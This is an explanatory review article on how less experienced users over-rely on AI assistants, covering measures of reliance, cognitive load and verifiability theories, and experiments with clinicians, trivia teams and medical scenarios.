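# Over-reliance on AI assistants among less experienced users, and whether assistants should adjust their detail to the user

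## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. Over-reliance on an assistant means accepting a wrong answer or handing over a task that the assistant cannot do well. People who know little about a subject often ask because they could not have produced the answer themselves, so they have little to check it against. Companies that build assistants must therefore decide whether to give these users fuller answers, shorter ones, or answers fitted to what they already know.

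A medical case report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes one such failure. A 60-year-old man had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide, bought online, in place of salt. He arrived at an emergency department saying that his neighbor was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter; the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. His doctors, who recognized the danger he had missed, later asked ChatGPT 3.5, a model far behind those of late 2026, what could replace chloride, and the answer again included bromide. The reply included a note that context matters but no health warning.

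The man and his doctors are less comparable than they seem. Nobody treating him saw his conversation, and the doctors think that whatever he read about swapping chloride for bromide probably concerned another use, such as cleaning. They also already had a diagnosis when they typed their question, which experts usually don't. There was still a real gap between him and the doctors as readers, and the possible confusion over cleaning also matters, because an answer that is right for one purpose can be wrong for another.

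### Trust and reliance

Engineers studied this problem long before language models. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review in *Human Factors*, takes its examples from ships, aircraft and factories. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Writers on AI now call these errors over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses "over-reliance" to mean accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice.

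Lee and See distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. They define trust as roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could lose by it. With an assistant, trust is the user's belief that its answers are good, and reliance is what the user does, such as copying the answer, acting on it, or handing over the job. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. In their account, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

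People also use AI that they don't trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about explanations from people and from AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They thought AI was error-prone and used it anyway, because it was private and always available. One called it "terrible at math" and also described it as the only option at 2 AM. Eight interviews can't show how common this is, but they make it doubtful that lowering someone's trust will by itself change what they do. In an older and odder result that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one experimental condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Because people's answers about trust can differ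 this much from their behavior, a questionnaire is a poor substitute for counting errors.

Users' trust should be calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how likely the answer is to be right. Lee and See add that trust should be specific to a particular function at a particular moment, rather than applied to the machine as a whole. With a general-purpose assistant, specificity may be harder to achieve than calibration, because someone who has watched the assistant write fifty good emails has learned very little about its advice on drug doses.

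*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of reliance: adoption, where people see the AI's answer and then decide what to do with it, and delegation, where they let the AI act before they know what it will produce. The study examined both in trivia tournaments, where a team could mute an AI teammate that kept answering too early and wrongly.

### Three ways of being inexperienced

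"Less experienced" can mean that a user lacks domain expertise (knowledge of the subject of the question), tool experience (practice with a particular assistant) or AI literacy (knowledge of how AI systems work and fail). A user can have one of these without the others. The 23 trivia players in Gor and colleagues' study were experts in their domain, having competed for 3.2 years on average, and several had appeared on national game shows. But they were new to the tool and at the start knew nothing about their AI teammates, which the organizers had hidden behind nicknames. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which lawyers filed a court brief with six non-existent, machine-generated citations. These lawyers presumably knew the law better than they knew language models. Domain expertise can also be narrower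 than the user thinks. The man who ate bromide had studied nutrition in college, which, according to the case report, partly inspired his experiment.

More experience does not always mean more caution. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students who were less familiar with it. This is an effect of experience with the tool, and we cannot tell from it alone whether the pilots were over-relying or making good use of equipment that worked.

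Research has not separated these senses well. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and researchers have mostly recorded expertise by asking participants to rate themselves. Self-ratings are least reliable for people who know little, the group of most concern, because they may not realize how little they know. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health information, reports from earlier studies that limited AI literacy and poor self-assessment can undermine good reliance decisions even when people receive extra guidance.

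### What "detail" consists of

The detail in an answer consists of its length, the reasons it gives, definitions of its terms, its sources, and any statement of how uncertain it is. A developer can change one of these without changing the others, though experiments often change two at once.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came close to separating length from stated uncertainty. They had GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all well behind current models, explain answers in nine styles that combined three lengths with three levels of confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest explanations, at about nine words, gave only the answer and whether the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Length therefore varied independently of stated confidence but not of whether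 the explanation gave reasons, since the briefest ones gave none.

One of their sample questions is what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. The answer is velocity. GPT-3.5's default explanation starts with that answer and needlessly repeats it at the end. Its short, confident explanation is worse because it justifies the right answer with the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions (momentum is). A beginner could easily accept this reason along with the answer, while a physicist would ignore it. A measure that looks only at whether the user accepted a right answer would count the beginner's response as a success.

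A terse answer gives a result with little or no explanation, but it can be plain or dense. Pal and colleagues showed their students two short, correct replies to the question of what loop current is. One reads "Loop current is the imagined current flowing around a loop", which tells a beginner almost nothing new. The other mentions mesh analysis, a defined direction and circuit equations in 22 words, so it helps only a reader who already knows what a mesh is.

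Studies of over-reliance also need to distinguish explanations from evidence, because an explanation can tell a reader why an answer might be right, but the reader needs the evidence to check it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared a bare answer with four kinds of added reasoning: the text the model generates on its way to an answer, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, and an explanation that argues both for and against it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, varied the explanation while letting participants open the underlying evidence separately.

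### Counting the errors

To illustrate the measures, suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Three users each accept some of the answers and reject the rest.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 72 | 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 100% | 50% | 10% |
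| Under-reliance (share of right answers rejected) | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| False-trust share (share of accepted answers that are wrong) | 20% | 12.2% | 4% |
| Correct decisions (right accepted plus wrong rejected) | 80 | 82 | 66 |

Palod and colleagues measure the false-trust share, which for User B is 10 wrong answers out of 82 accepted, or 12.2%. User C has by far the lowest share but also the fewest correct decisions, having rejected 32 right answers along with 18 wrong ones. Palod and colleagues warn that a user who judged every answer wrong would do best on false trust but get no use out of the assistant.

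User C is still slightly better than User B at telling right answers from wrong ones. This ability is called discrimination, and it is distinct from a general readiness to accept answers. User B accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. User C accepts 60% and 10%, a gap of 50. User A has no gap. C does worse than B overall because C is too reluctant to accept answers from an assistant that is usually right.

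The ranking of the three users depends on how often the assistant is right. If their habits stay the same but only half the answers are right, as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, who gave each participant four right and four wrong answers, C makes 75 correct decisions, B makes 70 and A makes 50. If 90 answers in 100 are right, A comes first with 90, ahead of B with 86. An uncomfortable feature of this count is that, as assistants improve, it becomes harder for a user with any judgment to outscore one with none. The false-trust share also depends on the assistant's accuracy. For B, whose behavior has not changed, it is 35.7% when half the answers are right and 5.8% when nine in ten are. Comparing that share across studies with different error rates is therefore close to meaningless.

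The count also weights both kinds of error equally. If accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one, C does better than B in the original example. That ratio is plausible for advice about medicines but unlikely for restaurant recommendations. Rejecting a wrong answer also doesn't provide the right one, so a novice who turns down bad advice may still not know what to do.

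All of this takes acceptance as a sign of reliance, which it may not be, since the user could have held the same view beforehand. For this reason 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then revise if they wished. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that count under this design. A user who starts out right and meets wrong advice either holds firm (correct self-reliance) or switches (over-reliance). One who starts out wrong and meets right advice either switches (correct AI reliance) or holds firm (incorrect self-reliance). When user and AI agree from the start, nobody can infer reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds the same restriction into a formula:

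reliance level = Pr(the final choice is the AI's | the AI's and the human's recommendations differ)

This restriction is simple, but it leaves out cases that matter for novices. One is when a user with a mistaken idea asks an assistant, gets the same mistake back, and keeps it. Raees and Papangelis show that this counts as over-reliance under an older measure but not under the newer one. Another is when a user has no idea at all, and so has no first answer to abandon. Over-reliance rates also have different denominators. The 1.7% that Gor and colleagues report is a share of the cases in which the human team was right at first, which were only 42.8% of the total. User B's 50% is a share of all wrong answers, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

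Some researchers ask for confidence instead of a yes or no. Steyvers and colleagues had participants state the probability that each answer was correct, and scored the replies in two ways. For calibration they sorted the ratings into bins by confidence and compared average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were actually right:

calibration error = Σ (ratings in bin ÷ all ratings) × |average confidence − share right|

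To measure discrimination, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. For example, a user who rates every answer from the invented assistant at 80% has a calibration error of zero but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

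### What each kind of study can measure

Surveys measure stated trust. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents said they at least somewhat trusted these models on topics such as elections, legal matters and health, and using the models was the strongest predictor of trusting them. Such a survey cannot show whether the trust was deserved, or whether people trust the models because they use them or the reverse.

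Controlled experiments can fill in every row of the table above because the researchers know which answers are wrong. But the researchers also choose how many are wrong, and participants judge answers to questions they never wanted answered. The method works poorly for conversations, because a user may go back and forth with an assistant for twenty minutes without clearly accepting an answer at any one point.

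Observational studies are closer to ordinary use but allow much less scoring. Conversation logs record what people type next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show little about people's private beliefs or later decisions. Interviews provide people's own accounts of their reasons. A case report like the one on bromide shows that a harm can happen, but not how often.

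Learning trials measure what people can do once the assistant is taken away, usually with a test they take alone. Someone could accept only correct answers from the assistant for a whole term and still fail that test. Tests of adaptive systems need to establish whether the assistant's expertise estimate (its judgment of how much the user knows about the current question) is accurate, and whether adjusting the answer to that estimate leads to better decisions. Developers' published rules are evidence only of what companies want their assistants to do.

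## Theory: why the useful amount of detail may depend on what the reader knows

The best-developed theory about how much detail to give comes from research on teaching, and it concerns how well people learn from correct material. Researchers who study decisions made with AI have separate, partly conflicting theories about whether people notice when an assistant is wrong.

### Cognitive load and the expertise reversal effect

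Cognitive load theory starts from the limited capacity of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 1998) describes long-term memory, by contrast, as an effectively unlimited store of schemas, which are organized pieces of knowledge that people can use more or less automatically. A schema lets someone treat many details as a single thing. For example, an electrician may see one familiar circuit in a wiring diagram where an apprentice sees thirty lines and symbols.

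Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory. Kalyuga's (2007) review, *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, separates intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the material and is necessary for learning, from extraneous load, which is effort wasted because of how the material is presented. Both depend on the reader as well as the text. A beginner with too little guidance has to search for a solution by trial and error, which uses up the working memory needed for learning. A knowledgeable reader with full guidance has to match each explanation against what they already know, which takes effort and teaches them nothing.

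The theory therefore predicts that guidance that helps beginners can be useless or harmful to people who already know the subject. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed the evidence for this pattern, which is still known by that name. "Expertise" here means knowledge of a particular task or subject. Kalyuga remarks that even preschool children could be experts at some paper-folding tasks. By the same standard, a heart surgeon with a question about tax is a novice.

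*Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, 1998) reports the classic experiments, in which trainees learned from electrical wiring diagrams. Some studied diagrams with explanatory text embedded in them, and others studied the diagrams alone. The researchers then trained everyone intensively and repeated the comparison as the trainees became more expert. At first, trainees who had the embedded text scored 1.67 standard deviations higher on a test of operation and troubleshooting and 1.89 higher on a test of finding faults. With training this advantage shrank and then reversed, until trainees who had the diagram alone scored 0.44 and 0.88 standard deviations higher. The more expert trainees also rated the bare diagram as easier to process. Kalyuga's review lists only 17 people for the novice comparison and 30 for the expert one, so the exact sizes deserve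 little weight. The reversal is harder to dismiss, because a later study in mechanical engineering also found it, using spoken explanations instead of written ones.

In that experiment beginners gained far more from the text than experts lost, which would favor full answers if an assistant had to treat everyone alike. But other studies don't show the same imbalance. Yeung and colleagues, also in 1998, moved the definitions of unfamiliar words from a glossary at the end of a text to directly above each word, which is roughly what an assistant does when it defines terms as it goes. The change improved comprehension among fifth-grade pupils (by 0.30 standard deviations) but reduced it among university students (by 0.53).

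Psychologists disagree about why experts do worse with more help. McNamara and colleagues (1996) added explanations to a science text and found that readers who knew little about the subject benefited. Knowledgeable readers did better with the sparse version on questions that required inference, though both groups did better with the fuller version on questions that asked them only to reproduce what the text said. The researchers thought the gaps in the sparse version had made knowledgeable readers think harder. Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) quotes their conclusion that overly explicit writing "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say". Kalyuga prefers an explanation based on cognitive load, and notes that experts in similar experiments rated the sparse material as less demanding. This counts against McNamara's account,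 under which the sparse material should have been more work. The disagreement matters in practice because, if terse answers help experts only by making them fill in the gaps, they won't help an expert who is in a hurry and doesn't bother.

The effect also has limits that matter for assistants. In a simulation of the gas laws for middle-school students, Lee and colleagues (2006) found that added pictures helped weaker students and hindered stronger ones when the material involved two variables, but helped everybody when it involved three. An expert with a hard enough question may need the same help as a beginner. Kalyuga expects redundant text to do most harm when knowledgeable readers can't avoid processing it, as with words printed inside a diagram. Someone reading a chatbot's answer, however, can skip a paragraph. These experiments also measured learning from correct instructions, so they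 don't show whether a trainee would have noticed an error such as a mislabeled wire.

### Explanations as a way to make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is closer to a choice than to a bias. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it reduces the effort of checking enough. Psychologists have often explained over-reliance as a bias, for example a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

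They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, not a language model, suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. People working alone were right about as often, so accepting every suggestion brought no advantage. For some participants, the AI also drew its path on the maze, which ran through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong exits. On mazes of 50 by 50, which take real effort to solve, it reduced this over-reliance.

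Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave other participants the same path in words ("left, left, up, right, down..."). These directions contained everything needed to catch the error, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time, and over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation at all. In another version, the AI's path turned blue after crossing a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation, and they gave up about 19 credits more for the drawn path than for the written one.

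Fok and Weld (2023) generalize the argument in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that an accurate account of how the AI reached it matters little. They compiled 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the person and the AI together failed to beat whichever was better alone. In three, the pair did better, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, the pair did better with explanations, and these were the only five where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed checking. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because they made those judgments after the results were published.

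Two of their examples show that the same kind of explanation can help a reader check one answer but not another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm it at a glance. If it decides that a film review is positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the highlights look reassuring, but only someone who reads the whole review will find out that it ends by calling the film terrible.

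Fok and Weld also discuss a harder maze question, in which people must say which of three exits is nearest. They conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, but that drawing only the path to the recommended exit would not help much, because nobody can tell from one path whether another is shorter. People often ask assistants questions of this form, such as which laptop to buy or which treatment to try first. If the conjecture holds for these questions, a short comparison of several options would be more useful than a long argument for one.

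Novices may lack the knowledge they need to check an answer. Fok and Weld write that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognize a solution. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes partly because they require no special knowledge, so their experiments did not compare experts with novices. Everyone knows that a path cannot go through a wall, but a patient who reads a flawed explanation of a drug interaction may have no comparable rule to apply. The mazes were also easier to check because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, while an assistant can give a wrong answer with an explanation that contains nothing obviously false.

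Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a guide for designers, applies Fok and Weld's argument by recommending that designers provide evidence users can check. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire. For example, they might make an answer more persuasive.

### Length and fluency as signs of competence

On the rival account, readers who can't judge an answer's content judge its form instead. They treat length, fluent prose and technical vocabulary as signs that the writer knows the subject, and trust the answer more because of them. This habit was fairly sensible when the writers were human, because writing a page of fluent detail about kidney disease required some knowledge of the subject, but a language model can write that page just as easily when it is wrong.

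Most of the studies behind this account are about whether an explanation is given, and only some are about its length. Fok and Weld cite several in which merely adding an explanation raised people's trust in the AI's recommendation, including one where the quality of the explanation made no difference. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer.

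The cue account could also explain some cases where explanations seemed to help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier studies found that explanations improved results only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. In that situation, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's answers will raise their scores, including an explanation they haven't read.

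The written directions in the maze experiments are some evidence against the cue account. If people treated explanations as signs of competence, the directions should have increased over-reliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues found that they did not. This was a weak test, however, because a list of turns is very different from fluent prose and the researchers had deliberately removed features of the task known to affect trust.

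### A small model of checking

Both accounts fit into one simple rule. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any study. Suppose a user checks an answer when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance, as the user sees it, that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would find the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. Let L be 60 minutes of wasted work, and measure c in minutes as well.

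| User and answer | p | d | c | p × d × L | Checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, terse answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Novice, terse answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 1.8 | No |
| Novice, explanation that makes checking easier | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Expert, explanation that only reassures | 0.02 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.08 | No |

The novice has good reason to skip the check, because ten minutes of checking would save less than two on average. To make checking worthwhile, the explanation has to both raise d, the chance of spotting an error, and lower c, the time checking takes. Cutting the time to three minutes without raising d would not be enough, nor would doubling d if checking still took ten minutes.

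The improvement is also easily lost, because an explanation that makes an answer easier to check can make the user less likely to check it. Suppose the explanation makes the answer look slightly more reliable, so that the novice's p falls from 0.1 to 0.08. Checking is now worth 2.9 minutes but takes three, so the novice stops checking.

Whether the reassured expert is wrong to stop checking depends on how often the assistant makes errors. Checking 100 answers would take 300 minutes. If 10 of them are wrong, checking would save 540 minutes, so the expert should have kept checking. If only two are wrong, it would save 108 minutes, so stopping is sensible.

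Fok and Weld draw a related distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and by its strategy. In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time works with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, the person should accept the AI's answer, and this is a good strategy even when that answer turns out to be wrong. Most experiments judge over-reliance by outcomes, so an expert who has sensibly stopped checking a very accurate assistant will still score 100% for over-reliance.

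The model depends on users having a reasonable idea of all four quantities, which is doubtful for novices in particular. The man who took bromide spent three weeks in hospital. With a loss that large, almost any suspicion would have made checking worthwhile, so if the rule describes him at all, he must have thought an error was nearly impossible, harmless, or beyond his ability to find.

### Where the predictions conflict

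The accounts lead to different expectations about who should get which kind of answer.

| | Cognitive load | Cost of checking | Cues of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, terse answer | Learns little, because the missing steps take too much effort to work out | Seldom checks, so accepts most errors | Accepts less, whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Novice, full answer | Learns more, unless too much is new at once | Catches more errors only if the detail is something a novice can check | Accepts more, whether the answer is right or wrong |
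| Expert, terse answer | Learns as much or more | Checks from memory when that is quick, but may not on a hard question | Judges mostly by content |
| Expert, full answer | Learns less, unless the material is hard | Catches more errors on hard questions, with little change on easy ones | May accept a little more and check less |

The accounts conflict most when a novice reads a detailed answer that is wrong. If the detail includes something the novice can check, such as a quotation from a reliable source that contradicts the answer, the cost-of-checking account predicts that the novice will accept fewer errors, while the cue account predicts more. Cognitive load theory makes no direct prediction about acceptance, but it suggests that a clear and complete explanation of a mistake may teach the mistake well.

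Cognitive load theory suggests giving experts short answers, while the account based on the effort of checking suggests showing them the work when a question is so hard that even they would struggle to verify the result on their own. An assistant can do both if a short answer can include the evidence needed to check it, which is easier when that evidence is a citation than when it is a twenty-step calculation.

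An experiment that only compares long answers with short ones cannot show whether detail impresses people or helps them check the answer, because longer answers usually look more impressive and also contain more to check. The experiment would have to vary the two separately, for instance by comparing a long explanation that contains nothing checkable with a short one that gives a decisive source. It would also need to include both right and wrong answers. If length works as a cue, people given longer answers should accept more of both and be no better at telling them apart. If detail works by making answers easier to check, people should get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

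## Experiments comparing how far novices and experts rely on AI answers

Novices ought to accept more of a good assistant's answers than experts do, because the assistant is more often right where they would be wrong. Heavier reliance among novices is therefore not a mistake in itself, but it becomes one if they are also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and so accept too many wrong ones. Few experiments with language models have given the same task to people with different levels of knowledge. The clearest comparison comes from mammography and used a simulated AI.

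### Clinicians with more and less experience

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

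| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups scored within three points of each other. When they were wrong, the very experienced group scored almost 26 points higher than the inexperienced group, but still got fewer than half of the scans right. A hospital that tested its staff only on scans the AI had read correctly would therefore see little effect of experience.

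These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones but include no baseline without suggestions. Some of the inexperienced radiologists might have misread the same scans on their own, so the wrong suggestions may have done less damage than the table implies. The system's error rate was also high. If the radiologists behaved the same way with a system that erred on two scans in 100, the inexperienced would rate 78.5% of scans correctly and the very experienced 81.6%. They might behave differently, though, because people have little reason to look for errors in a system that is nearly always right.

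*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites work in which junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI output more often. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided baseline.

Evidence on experience is more limited for language models. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a 2026 study of 42 orthopedic physicians, found no significant difference between intermediate and senior physicians in how much a model's help improved their diagnoses (P = .10). However, the study did not include junior doctors, and the paper warns that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

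Even experienced doctors can be almost like novices when diagnosing a rare disease. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians made a diagnosis, then a second after seeing a model's answer and a third after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better than the first and sometimes worse, and seeing the reasoning did not undo the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the odds ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 5,900. The physicians also tended to rate the biased answers poorly, which suggests that some of them noticed a problem but could not find the right diagnosis themselves.

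### Stronger and weaker trivia teams

Gor and colleagues used trivia tournaments to study reliance on language models more closely. All 23 players were experienced, so "low skill" here means low for a competitor. For each part of a bonus question, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and gave a final answer for points. The AI teammates ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models much less capable than those of late 2026.

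The teams used this help well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate's 59.4%, but their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. When a team started wrong and an AI had the right answer, the team failed to adopt it in 3.9% of cases, while teams that started right switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.7%.

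These rates come from roughly 39 and 11 decisions. The totals behind them, 998 and 666, also add up to more than the 1,440 bonus decisions the study recorded, so the difference between the rates deserves limited weight. The 1.7% is low partly because at least one AI agreed with the team's right answer in 604 of the 666 cases. In the other 62, where the AI teammates contradicted the team, the team switched to a wrong answer 12.9% of the time. About half of the under-reliance came from 31 cases in which one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team while the other had the right answer. Teams kept their wrong answer in 64.5% of those cases.

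How sure a team was of its first answer made a large difference.

| | Team was confident | Team was unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a wrong answer although an AI had the right one | 16.9% of 178 | 1.1% of 820 |
| Dropped a right answer for an AI's wrong one | 1.3% of 632 | 8.8% of 34 |

An expert who is unsure about a question is temporarily in much the same position as a novice. Teams with no answer, or little confidence in their own, adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. Given how poor the alternative was, this doesn't look like over-reliance. The 8.8% in the table represents three decisions.

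The evidence on skill is contradictory. In an appendix, Gor and colleagues write that high-skill players were better calibrated than low-skill ones, with gaps of 8% and 22%, but they don't define the gap or explain how they divided the players. Their main analysis found that a team's skill at trivia did not predict its skill at using AI. Teams of middling skill balanced their reliance best, while one strong team relied on AI too little and one weak team relied on it too much. Another strong team was the only one of the nine that failed to gain points by muting its AI teammates, because it muted them too readily. Nine teams are too few to establish a pattern, but these cases fit the idea that knowledge affects which mistake people make more than how many they make.

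Experience with the tool seems to have helped everyone. Over the bonus rounds, the share of inaccurate answers fell from 28% to 18%. When the two AI teammates disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. However, trivia players find out almost at once whether an answer was right, while someone who asks an assistant about a tenancy agreement may not find out for a year.

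### Wrong advice and the loss of "I don't know"

Novices can often choose not to answer a question, but most experiments on reliance don't give them that option. In five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline any question. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could also consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, whose answers were almost always wrong because the researchers had picked details that online text seldom mentions.

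In the experiment with the largest effect, which had 310 participants, access to the AI cut the share of questions that people declined to answer from 44% to 3%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, the share answered correctly fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake.

Another of the experiments, with 843 people, shows how often right and wrong answers replaced the missing "I don't know" responses. Half of the participants won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the other two shares.

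| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under that payment rule, people with access to the AI would have lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it 3 cents. People with access were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, declined more often and got more right, as the cost-of-checking account predicts, although the researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it, and the share of declined questions still fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

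The study does not split its results by knowledge of film, so we can't tell whether enthusiasts resisted the advice better than casual viewers. But the group with the AI attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

When an assistant is usually right, a person who stops saying "I don't know" may be acting sensibly, and researchers can't distinguish good judgment from deference. If they make the advice wrong on purpose, they can at least measure how much deference harms people's answers, though the result depends on the questions they choose. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5 and two other recent models, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. Participants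 also had no particular reason to expect an assistant to be wrong nearly every time, and six questions gave them little chance to notice that it was.

Artificial tasks can also prevent experts from using some of their expertise. Physicians in the orthopedic study could not consult textbooks, guidelines or the internet between their two attempts at a diagnosis. In a clinic, an experienced doctor who doubts an AI's suggestion can order another test or call a colleague, and part of the doctor's expertise is knowing when to do so. Such experiments may therefore understate how well experts catch errors in practice, though they may also overstate it, because a doctor in an experiment on AI advice has more reason to be suspicious than one at the end of a long shift.

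### Novices who get too little from a good assistant

Novices can do badly with an assistant even when they don't over-rely on it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

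When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. People using a model chose the right next step less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

Much of the models' help was lost before users had an answer to accept or reject. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they were given the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. A patient with a headache may not know that a stiff neck matters, but a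 doctor would ask about it.

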